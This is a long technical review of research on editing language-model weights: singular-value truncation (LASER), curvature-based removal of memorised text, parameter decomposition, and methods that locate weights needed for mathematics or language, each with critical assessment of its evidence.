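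The intact model could also name the right country. When allowed to continue writing, it produced "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", which is wrong only about the region, while the truncated model wrote "Madrid is located in Spain". Chen and colleagues note that a better prompt has the same effect as truncation. The intact model predicts "Spain" after "Madrid is located in the country of".

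The test format may therefore account for much of GPT-J's gain on CounterFact, where it could write only one token and lost the point if that token was "the". Llama-2 could write up to ten tokens on the same test and gained only 2 points. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J was also allowed ten tokens on WikidataQA and still gained 14 points. Writing "the" less often does explain why perplexity gets worse, since "the" is often the right word in ordinary text.

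Chen and colleagues found the same competition in sentences that require copying a name, such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". They tested 100 such sentences on Pythia-1B partway through its training. The correct name was on average 2.3 times as probable as "the", and truncating one MLP raised this to 12.3 times. Since the correct name was already more probable, truncation made the model more confident but didn't give it a new ability.

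Checkpoints from Pythia's training show that the model learned to predict "the" after a preposition within about ten steps, but took about 2,000 steps to start preferring the right name.

### A small model that learns noise

To find out why such a division might arise, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial task. The vocabulary has 65 characters and an extra token called noise. One character is the trigger, and whenever it appears, the next token is equally likely to be noise or the correct character for that sequence. For example, if the trigger is "q", it might be followed by either "m" or noise in one sequence, and by either "t" or noise in the next. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict what comes next.

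The noise token has the same role as "the" because it is a good guess after "q" in every sequence. The model can find the correct character only by looking back at what followed earlier occurrences of "q".

The trained model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, which is correct for its training data. Deleting the second layer's MLP raised the probability of the correct character to about 0.98. That layer's attention had learned to focus on earlier correct characters and ignore the noise after other occurrences of the trigger. Deleting the first layer's MLP instead made the model predict noise with high probability.

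Here the MLP stores the frequent association, while attention attends to earlier tokens. But where the association is stored depended on the model's design. When Chen and colleagues replaced the second MLP with a linear layer, deleting the first layer's MLP became the better way to remove the noise.

### Why does the MLP learn the frequent association first?

Chen and colleagues answer this with a theorem about the first step of training. They simplify the network to one attention module and one linear layer, which stands in for the MLP, and start all the trainable weights at zero. With $N$ ordinary tokens and the noise token, the untrained model assigns each token a probability of $1/(N+1)$.

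Training raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the others. In the linear layer, the score that the trigger gives to token $k$ changes by the learning rate times the average, over the training sequences, of

$$\mathbb{1}\{y=k\}-\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $y$ is the next token and the first term is 1 if $y=k$ and 0 otherwise. If noise follows the trigger with probability $\alpha$, the expected changes are

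$$\text{noise: } \ \alpha-\frac{1}{N+1}, \qquad \text{each ordinary token: } \ \frac{1-\alpha}{N}-\frac{1}{N+1}$$

For 65 characters and $\alpha=0.5$, these are about 0.485 and −0.007. Every sequence ends with the same trigger and half of them continue with noise, so the updates in favour of noise add up. The correct character varies from sequence to sequence, so no single character gains much.

Attention learns to predict the noise more slowly than the linear layer because, before training, it weights all positions equally. The value matrix therefore receives an average over the whole sequence, in which the trigger makes up only a small share. The value matrix's first step increases the noise token's lead by about $\alpha/N$, compared with about $\alpha$ for the linear layer. With 65 characters and equal learning rates, that is 65 times less. The value matrix also needs many more training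 sequences before this weak signal stands out from chance variation, and the number needed grows with $N$. By then, the linear layer has learned to predict the noise, and attention can specialise in finding the correct character.

The theorem covers only one step of a very simple network. One derivation in the appendix, about how attention learns to avoid the noise, also assumes that the noise token is rarer than the others, which isn't true of "the", the most common word in English. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation would give the opposite result if noise were more common.

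### How can truncation remove noise?

A further theorem covers truncation, which means keeping a few components rather than deleting a whole MLP. It applies to a model without MLPs, where a single matrix has to store both the correct answers and the noise. The proof assumes two inputs, each with its own correct answer, and noise in 20% to 40% of the training examples.

A made-up matrix for 30% noise shows how this works. The columns are the two inputs, and the rows are the scores for the first answer, the second answer and noise:

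$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.85 & -4.85\\ -4.85 & 2.85\\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.85 & -3.85\\ -3.85 & 3.85\\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1\\ -1 & -1\\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The softmax turns the first column of the full matrix into probabilities of 70% for the correct answer, almost zero for the other answer and 30% for noise. The two matrices on the right are its singular components, with strengths of about 7.7 and 3.5. The stronger one distinguishes the two inputs, while the weaker one favours noise for either input. Removing the weaker component raises the probability of the correct answer to 98% and lowers that of noise to 2%.

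Chen and colleagues prove that training leads to this arrangement. The noise probability of the full matrix converges to the noise rate in the training data, whereas that of the rank-1 truncation shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is training time. A truncated model can therefore be more accurate than its training data.

There is a large gap between this theorem and LASER. LASER mostly helps when it truncates MLPs, which the theorem doesn't cover. With more than two inputs, the noise still takes up only one component, while the correct answers need $N-1$. The theorem therefore supports removing only one component, but LASER often removes 99% of them. The theorem proves that small components can hold noise that hides a correct answer, but not that this happens in GPT-J.

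### Does truncation improve mathematics?

If late MLPs interfere with reasoning in general, truncating one should also help on GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution. In each model, Chen and colleagues kept 2% of the rank of one MLP output matrix, in the 28th of 32 layers in Phi-3 and the 27th of 32 in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt.

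| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| Phi-3, truncated | 66.1 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truncated | 46.1 | 50.7 | 55.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truncated | 73.6 | 75.6 | 77.7 | 77.0 |

Truncation helped all three models when the prompt had one or two examples and hurt all three when it had four or eight. Eight is the standard number for this test. The only large gain was 10 points, for Phi-3 with one example, and adding a second example instead of truncating raised the score by 16 points. The Llama gains of about 1 point are small enough to be chance.

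Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may remove spurious associations here too. But then it is unclear why the benefit vanishes when the prompt contains more examples, since the problems need just as much reasoning. A more modest explanation is that one example doesn't show the model clearly enough how to lay out a solution, and truncation happens to push it towards a suitable form. In the Madrid case, too, a clearer prompt made truncation unnecessary. Sorting the errors Phi-3 makes when given one example into wrong sums and badly formed answers would help to decide between the two explanations.

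Removing 98% of the rank of a late MLP matrix lowered these models' scores with eight examples by only 0.4 to 2.7 points, so most of that matrix's components contribute little to grade-school mathematics.

### Later versions of LASER

Sreeram and colleagues mainly wanted a faster search. They estimate from a single backward pass how the loss would change if each singular value shrank a little:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top G\, v_i$$

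where $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. This picks out about five promising matrices in GPT-J, so there is no need to try all 56. They also split each matrix into blocks of rows and truncate every block separately, on the theory that different rows carry different kinds of noise.

With a full search, the blocks raised GPT-J's average gain across the eight tests from 8.2 to 11.9 points. Nearly all of that increase comes from Epistemic Reasoning, where the score of 62.9 probably reflects a different default answer. On the other seven tests, the blocks added an average of 0.6 points. The faster version needed only 100 examples. Sreeram and colleagues say this is because the adaptation mostly concerns the format of prompts and answers, which a few examples reveal. This supports the view that LASER changes how a model answers more than how well it reasons.

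Other successors decompose several matrices together. *TRAWL* (2024) reports accuracy gains of up to 16% for RoBERTa and GPT-J on three of LASER's tests. According to *TensorLLM* (2025), which extends the idea to attention heads, TRAWL's method worked only on MLPs. That agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that truncating attention matrices helped less.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) offers some independent support for Chen and colleagues' idea. It studies how fine-tuning changes a weight matrix when the training data contain a shortcut, meaning a cue that tends to accompany the right answer without being a reason for it. On four language tasks, removing the smallest singular components of this change kept the accuracy gained from fine-tuning and made the model rely less on the shortcut. The paper claims only that the shortcut tends to sit among the smaller components and the task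 among the larger ones. It warns against concluding that the shortcut occupies a tiny, weak remainder, because the singular values of these changes fall off slowly.

Which components are useful also depends on the prompt. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) selects the components to keep for each prompt separately, and its compressed models have lower perplexity and higher accuracy than models compressed with a fixed truncation. Some components that a fixed truncation discards must therefore be useful for some prompts.

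### When do small components matter?

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model by size and split them into ten equal groups. They removed one group at a time from all matrices of a given type. Removing the largest values did by far the most harm. But in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle did.

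One proposed explanation is based on the shape of the matrices. MLP matrices aren't square, and in a non-square random matrix even the smallest singular values are well above zero. Training can push one of them lower, which weakens the signal in that direction relative to the others, so a small singular value can be learned. In Pythia's MLPs, the smallest components aligned with the model's typical inputs only late in training. Since Pythia learns to predict "the" within about ten training steps, that association may well be in some of the many other components that LASER removes.

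To reconcile their result with LASER, Staats and colleagues propose that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. They removed the smallest tenth from BERT, an early language model, either before or after fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. Removing them before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, while removing them afterwards lowered it sharply. But only the model pruned beforehand had a chance to repair the damage during fine-tuning. Yet the smallest components mattered in the Pythia model, which had not been fine-tuned. In Chen and colleagues' GSM8K tests, truncation also affected the fine-tuned and original versions of Llama-3.1-8B in much the same way.

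The difference in method offers a simpler way to reconcile the two results. Staats and colleagues removed components from every layer and measured perplexity, whereas Sharma and colleagues searched for the one matrix whose truncation most improved the score on a particular test. Perplexity got worse in both studies.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, shows how a small component can decide an answer. The unembedding is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. Suppose the model is torn between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". A small change in the difference between their scores settles the matter, while a large change in the scores of thousands of implausible words has almost no effect. If a change moves the score of token $t$ by $\delta_t$, one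 can measure its size over the whole vocabulary of $V$ tokens or weight each pair of tokens by their probabilities:

$$D=\frac1V\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2, \qquad F=\frac12\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2$$

Singular values rank directions by $D$, which counts every pair equally, while $F$ estimates how much the prediction changes. If "cup" and "glass" each have probability one half, raising one score by $\varepsilon$ and lowering the other by $\varepsilon$ gives $D=2\varepsilon^2$ and $F=\varepsilon^2/2$. The same change to two very improbable words gives the same $D$ but makes $F$ almost zero.

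In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, Xu altered the final residual stream along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. These alterations moved the scores less than random alterations of the same length did, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. Truncating the unembedding by singular value also raised the loss more than removing random directions did.

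Xu studied the unembedding, not the MLPs that LASER truncates, but the finding suggests why removing small components could either help or hurt. If these components determine which of two likely words the model picks, removing them will look like an improvement when the other word is the test's correct answer.

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, ran the opposite experiment and removed the largest components. They deleted the top 1% of components in selected matrices of nine middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B:

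| Matrices truncated | Points lost on GSM8K | Points lost on MMLU with written reasoning | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, query and key | 25.1 | 13.8 | 0.10 |
| Attention, value and output | 14.7 | 7.5 | 0.08 |
| MLPs | 17.2 | 15.6 | 0.14 |
| All of these | 32.4 | 25.1 | 0.22 |
| Random control | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

Deleting the top components of the query and key matrices cut the model's score on the GSM8K math test by more than 40% but barely changed its perplexity. The score on a test of working out whom or what a word refers to in a long text also fell, from 73.6 to 61.8. Scores for common-sense questions and instruction-following fell much less.

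Shihab and colleagues also deleted the smallest components and at first saw a slight improvement. The improvement appeared only when they scaled up the remaining components to restore the matrix's original overall size, so they don't count it as a benefit of the deletion.

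## Can recall, arithmetic and logic be separated inside a weight matrix?

A partial separation seems possible. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed components from six MLP matrices in the 32-layer OLMo-2 7B. They ranked the components by how sensitive the model's predictions are to a change in each one, rather than by singular value, which measures only a component's strength. After the removal, the model recited far fewer passages from its training text and lost about a third of its score on GSM8K, but it did roughly as well as before on logic puzzles.

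### Ranking components by curvature

Le Cun and colleagues used the curvature of the loss to rank single weights. Merullo and colleagues use it to rank directions, each of which is a change to many weights across a matrix in fixed proportions. The loss is sharply curved in a direction if it rises steeply as the trained weights move that way, and flat if it hardly rises.

Suppose a matrix $W$ receives the input $a$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Adding a little of the component $uv^\top$ to $W$ changes the loss at the rate $(u\cdot g)(v\cdot a)$. The average square of this rate over many tokens gives an estimate of the curvature. An exact calculation for every direction in a large matrix would need far too much memory, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats the inputs and the gradients as independent:

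$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot g)^2 (v\cdot a)^2\big] \approx \big(u^\top G\,u\big)\big(v^\top A\,v\big), \qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top],\quad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

The edit then works as follows.

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. Record the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output, and average them into $A$ and $G$.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both. Those of $A$ are perpendicular directions $v_j$, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strong the inputs typically are in that direction. The eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$ do the same for the gradients.
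3. Rewrite the matrix in terms of these directions, as $W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$ with $C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$.
4. Give each pair of directions the score $\Pi_{ij}=\lambda_i\mu_j$.
5. Keep the highest-scoring pairs until their scores add up to 60% of the total, and set every other $C_{ij}$ to zero.

The small matrix used earlier to compare pruning methods, with 2 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 0.5 in the bottom row, shows what this ranking favours. Its second input is ten times as large as its first, so the eigenvalues of $A$ are in the ratio 1 to 100. Suppose also that the gradients at the two outputs are uncorrelated, with eigenvalues of 1 and 4. The eigenvectors are then simply the individual inputs and outputs, and the scores are:

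| Weight | Score $\Pi$ | Score times squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 |

The 0.5 alone accounts for 79% of the total score, so the method keeps it and deletes everything else. The score ignores the size of the weight. Le Cun and colleagues' saliency multiplies the curvature by the squared weight, as in the last column (apart from a factor of one half), and would be the same for the 1 and the 0.5. Merullo and colleagues' method can therefore delete a large component, and "60% of the curvature" can come from far fewer than 60% of the components.

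### Why does memorised text look flat?

Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharply curved. A model that has learned a passage word for word depends on precise weight values, and after a small change to them it can no longer recite the passage. Yet Merullo and colleagues delete the directions in which the loss is flattest to remove memorised text.

The two findings are compatible because the second concerns an average. If a model uses one direction for all of 1,000 passages, with a curvature of 1 on each, that direction's average curvature is 1. A direction used only to recite one passage, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on the rest, has an average of 0.1. It looks ten times flatter than the shared direction, although it is a hundred times sharper on the passage it is used for. Merullo and colleagues write that such idiosyncratic directions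 largely cancel in the average, but the estimate averages squares, which can't cancel, so they are diluted instead. According to Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, the average curvature of a direction that matters for one sample shrinks in proportion to the number of samples.

Measurements inside OLMo-2 fit this account. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly.

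### Results of the edit

Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25. They tested recitation by giving the model the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. A second test used famous quotations with the last 8 tokens missing. For comparison, they also truncated the MLP matrices of layer 21 by singular value and tried BalancedSubnet, an existing method that learns which individual weights to switch off to stop the model reciting a given list of passages.

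| | Intact | Curvature edit | Singular truncation | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

The rise in perplexity shows that the curvature edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text in general. But the damage was very uneven. The edited model kept these shares of its original scores:

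| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt (open book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Jin and colleagues had also found that closed-book recall failed before open-book reading when they pruned individual weights. The split between mathematics and logic is new. The mathematics tests include bare two-digit additions and subtractions, so the loss can't come only from trouble writing long solutions.

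Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It hardly changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. The ranking of relations comes from an earlier OLMo model and is only a rough guide to frequency. LASER had instead helped GPT-J most with rare facts, but it chose its truncation to raise such accuracy scores.

The loss of recall also depended on the form of the question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the history score fell only from 34.7% to 33.1%, and the psychology score rose by a point. The edited model may often recognise a fact among the options when it can no longer produce it. It kept 95% of its score on open-book TriviaQA, which also requires a written answer, so having to write the answer doesn't explain the loss by itself.

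### A wrong sum and a lucky answer

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. The intact model calculates 4 × 20 = 80 for Charleston and 2 × 80 = 160 for Toulouse, then adds 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model writes the same solution word for word up to the total, which it gives as 220.

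The plan and both multiplications are intact here. Removing whole layers produced similar slips in otherwise fluent solutions. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that other outputs of the edited model differ more from the original, and one example can't show how many of the lost points come from wrong sums. Checking every equation in the edited model's solutions, as Lim and colleagues did after pruning MLPs, would show this.

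They also offer a less convincing example of improved logic. The task is to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", and the correct answer is False. Both versions of the model wrongly conclude that "False or not (True)" is True. The intact model then combines this with the remaining False using "or" and answers True. The edited model uses "and" and answers False. It gets the right answer from a wrong intermediate value, so the example shows a lucky combination of errors rather than better reasoning.

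### How robust is the split between arithmetic and logic?

Individual test scores show a more mixed pattern than the ranges do. The last four rows of this table cover logic puzzles with fixed answer options, so guessing earns points.

| Test | Guessing | Intact | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 0 | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | about 0 | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
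| Counting objects in a list | about 0 | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| TriviaQA, closed book | about 0 | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Boolean expressions | 50 | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Who is lying? | 50 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| Putting seven objects in order | 14 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |
| Following seven objects as people swap them | 14 | 15.2 | 16.8 | 17.2 |

The last test can't show that logic survived, because the intact model already scored at chance. The puzzles about liars are much better evidence, since the model started well above chance and lost no accuracy. The gain on Boolean expressions is 12 questions out of 250.

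So some logical ability survived an edit that clearly harmed arithmetic. This is a single dissociation, and it could occur without any division inside the matrices, because the edit changed only MLPs in three late layers. If the model solves the logic puzzles with its attention modules or earlier layers, changing these six matrices would have little effect on its puzzle performance. A useful test would be to delete the most curved components of the same matrices. If logic then failed and arithmetic survived, the two would depend on different components of the same matrices. If everything failed, the curved components would just be generally important.

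Arithmetic may also look close to memory because the layers tested were chosen for their role in recitation. Merullo and colleagues searched for the layers where the edit best suppressed memorised text without doing too much harm elsewhere, then measured arithmetic and logic only in those layers.

The most important missing comparison is with singular truncation, for which Merullo and colleagues report no arithmetic or logic scores. In the 7B model, truncation suppressed memorised text about as well as the curvature edit, with about the same increase in perplexity, although the curvature edit worked better on quotations in the 1B model. If truncation also harmed arithmetic but spared logic, the split would have little to do with curvature. Removing a large part of a late MLP might simply damage precise calculation first.

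### Is arithmetic a kind of memory?

*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, by Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, suggests that a model handles sums like 30 + 60 using parts that it also uses for memorised sequences, and compares this to people who rely on multiplication tables. The activations offer some support for this. Two-digit sums activated the flat directions in the edited layers more strongly than ordinary text did, much as memorised passages do. Questions with a relevant fact in the prompt activated them less strongly than ordinary text did.

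This shows that arithmetic and memorised passages both use flat directions, but not that they use the same ones. A matrix has millions of these directions, so thousands of unrelated skills could each have their own. BalancedSubnet gives some evidence that the overlap is limited. It suppressed recitation of nearly all the training passages, while GSM8K fell only from 67.5 to 61.0. The comparison isn't quite fair, because BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact and often made the model write "measure measure measure" in place of the memorised text. It may have blocked particular recitations without removing much of the mechanism that produces them.

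A direction can also be flat for reasons unrelated to memory. Merullo and colleagues point out that it may hold precise and sophisticated mechanisms that the model rarely uses. A general procedure for addition would look flat if few of the 20 million tokens involved addition. The choice of calibration text raises the same problem for pruning. Calculating $A$ and $G$ from text full of sums should raise the curvature of whatever the model uses to add. If the same edit then left arithmetic intact but still removed memorised passages, the resemblance between arithmetic and memorisation would have come largely from the sample of text.

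### Does the separation depend on the text?

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of memorisation, because researchers can give some training images random labels, which a network can only memorise. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with random labels on 10% of its images, then edited its first and last MLPs. The edited model gave the memorised label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Singular truncation removed as many memorised labels, but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images.

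Bernstein and colleagues applied the same idea without the K-FAC approximation. They calculated the curvature exactly, one layer at a time, for a small image classifier (not a transformer), and kept only the most curved directions of a single layer. In one experiment, the network had memorised 500 images of random noise. With about 45 directions left in the first layer, it classified real images almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on real and noise images rose together as they kept more directions, so no number of directions separated memorisation from ordinary classification.

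In the experiment with mislabelled photographs, the result also depended on which images were used to estimate curvature. In one late layer, using correctly labelled images gave a clear separation between what the network had learned and what it had memorised. The separation was much weaker when the sample included the mislabelled images, and it disappeared when Bernstein and colleagues ranked the directions of all layers together. A component's place in the ranking therefore depends partly on the sample, which makes the worry about arithmetic more serious.

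They also trained a three-layer transformer on a toy version of in-context learning. Each prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new input. When the training data contains only a few rules, the model first learns to work out unfamiliar rules, then loses much of this ability as it memorises the familiar ones. Removing flat directions from the second layer's MLP made the model worse at memorised rules but better at unfamiliar ones, recovering about half of the ability it had lost since its best point in training. The same edit to that layer's attention module only hurt performance. This is closer to a separation of memory from reasoning than any of the OLMo-2 results, since the two abilities moved in opposite directions, but the model is tiny and its only task is linear regression.

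### Learning the components instead

Singular vectors and curvature eigenvectors both come from a fixed formula, and both sets of directions are perpendicular, but a network's mechanisms need not be. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which learns the components from what the network computes. The components should add up to the original weights, each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. The method worked on toy networks but was hard to scale up.

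*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method cheaper. It writes each matrix as a sum of components of the form $u_c v_c^\top$, as the singular value decomposition does, but they needn't be perpendicular and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network estimates how important each component is for a given input $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method replaces the matrix with

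$$W'(x)=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c \text{ drawn at random between } g_c(x) \text{ and } 1$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the estimated importance. A component with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any strength. Training penalises both changes in the model's output and high importances, so it favours components that the model can usually do without.

Weakening components by random amounts is a much stricter test than ordinary ablation. Suppose one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tested them only together would call both unimportant. Weakening one of them by a random amount changes the output, which shows that this conclusion is wrong. The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks.

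*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied a version of the method to GPT-2 small, using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found one component in the first layer's MLP that was active only on "Woods", and two that were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name. Suppressing these directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other examples. The model still named Tiger Woods when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

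Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stored the fact, but they note that researchers in earlier work could edit a fact in places that didn't store it. The first layer may only help the model recognise the name, with later layers supplying the sport. Asking the edited model where Woods was born would help test this. If it could no longer answer that either, the component would have more to do with recognising Woods than with linking him to golf.

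*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a very small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Its version of the method searches for the most harmful strengths as well as drawing them at random. It found about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Most of the attention components examined were spread over several heads, so removing a single head may damage several mechanisms without completely removing any of them.

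In one case study, the model had to close the angled bracket in "< u , v". It normally gives the closing angled bracket a probability of 55%. Removing the relevant output components of the third layer's attention module cut this to 2% and raised the probability of a round closing bracket from 8% to 28%. The model could still predict a closing bracket but could no longer pick the right kind, which is a much more specific deficit than removing a layer usually causes.

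The decomposition is far from complete. With only the components it marks as important, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant components that wreck the output when weakened. The model is also too small to be a good subject for studying arithmetic or logic, so the case studies concern brackets, pronouns and emoticons.

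Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried the approach on larger models. They trained each component to match a recurring pattern in the model's internal vectors, and required the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than the model's final prediction. To check whether the components made sense, they gave a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. For an attention matrix in Qwen3-8B, it succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 22% using Bushnaq and colleagues' method and 20% expected from guessing.

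Cao and colleagues also deleted the components that most affected a chosen pattern. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that pattern as when they deleted random components. However, they dropped the requirement that unimportant components can be weakened in any combination, so an easily interpreted component may not be one the model needs. The method does run on single matrices in models large enough to do arithmetic, so applying it to the MLPs that Merullo and colleagues edited could show whether sums and memorised passages use the same components or different ones that are equally rare.

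## Can the weights needed for reasoning be isolated as a subnetwork?

A subnetwork that carries out an ability should be both necessary and sufficient for it. Several groups have had some success in finding a small subnetwork that is necessary for mathematics and little else. The successful tests of sufficiency involve much simpler tasks, such as choosing the right closing bracket.

Early work on attention heads made isolating a subnetwork look promising. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, 2019) found that many heads could be removed from trained models with little effect, and that some layers could be reduced to a single head. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned an English–Russian translation model. They removed 38 of the 48 heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, and its BLEU score, which measures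 overlap with human translations, fell by only 0.15 points. The last heads to be removed had specialised roles, often ones a linguist would recognise. The few heads in Qwen3-8B's last layer that GSM8K performance depends on have not yet been shown to have such clear roles.

### Weights that matter for mathematics but not for reading

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for individual weights that matter for mathematics but not for other text. Their method, MathNeuro, uses the Wanda score (the size of a weight times the norm of its input), but selects the weights with the highest scores, whereas Wanda discards those with the lowest.

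1. Run 500 GSM8K training problems through the model and add up each attention and MLP weight's score over the problems.
2. Do the same with 500 items of other text, either from MMLU or from RACE, a test of reading comprehension.
3. In every layer, list the top $K$% of weights for each kind of text.
4. Select the weights that are on the mathematics list but not on the other one.

Christ and colleagues then set the selected weights to zero in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best value of $K$ was 15%, and the selected weights made up only 1.5% to 1.8% of the model. Deleting them removed nearly all of its ability to solve GSM8K problems, while its RACE and MMLU scores fell about as much as when the same number of random weights were deleted. Skipping step 4 and deleting the whole mathematics list ruined all three scores, but this also removed several times as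 many weights.

When Christ and colleagues repeated the selection with different sets of at least 100 samples, about 95% of the selected weights were the same. The damage also extended to MATH and MathQA, which were not used to select the weights, but performance on five tests of language and common sense was mostly unaffected.

The damage looks quite specific, but part of the contrast may come from how the benchmarks are scored. GSM8K requires a written solution, while RACE and MMLU have fixed answer options. In the example that Christ and colleagues print, the damaged model's GSM8K solution is incoherent, rather than fluent with an arithmetic error. MathQA also has fixed options, so the decline there is better evidence of lost mathematical ability, although models this small probably score little above chance on it even before the damage.

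Random weights are also a lenient control, because most of them score low on any text. A stricter control would delete weights that score highly on RACE but not on MMLU, to show how much harm comes from deleting high-scoring weights unrelated to mathematics. Deleting weights that matter for reading but not for mathematics could complete a double dissociation. Christ and colleagues leave other skills to future work.

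They also conclude that models spread mathematics throughout the network, since every block contained a similar number of the selected weights. But the method largely guarantees similar counts, because step 3 takes the same percentage of weights from every layer. The result therefore doesn't contradict Nepal and colleagues' finding that some layers are critical.

In a second experiment, Christ and colleagues multiplied the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8B model. GSM8K scores rose by 4% to 17%. I would be cautious about these gains because the test had only 200 problems, the figures are for whichever $K$ worked best, and scaling random weights sometimes raised scores too.

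### A localiser from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing its activity while people read sentences and while they read strings of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models 240 of each. Their units were the entries of the residual stream after every block, which makes 131,072 units in a Llama model with 32 blocks and vectors of length 4,096. They ranked the units by a t-value,

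$$t=\frac{\bar a_S-\bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240+s_N^2/240}}$$

where $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are a unit's average values for sentences and non-words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations.

Zeroing the top 1% of units badly damaged the language of all ten models tested. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the same number of random units were zeroed instead, it still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Even zeroing the top 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

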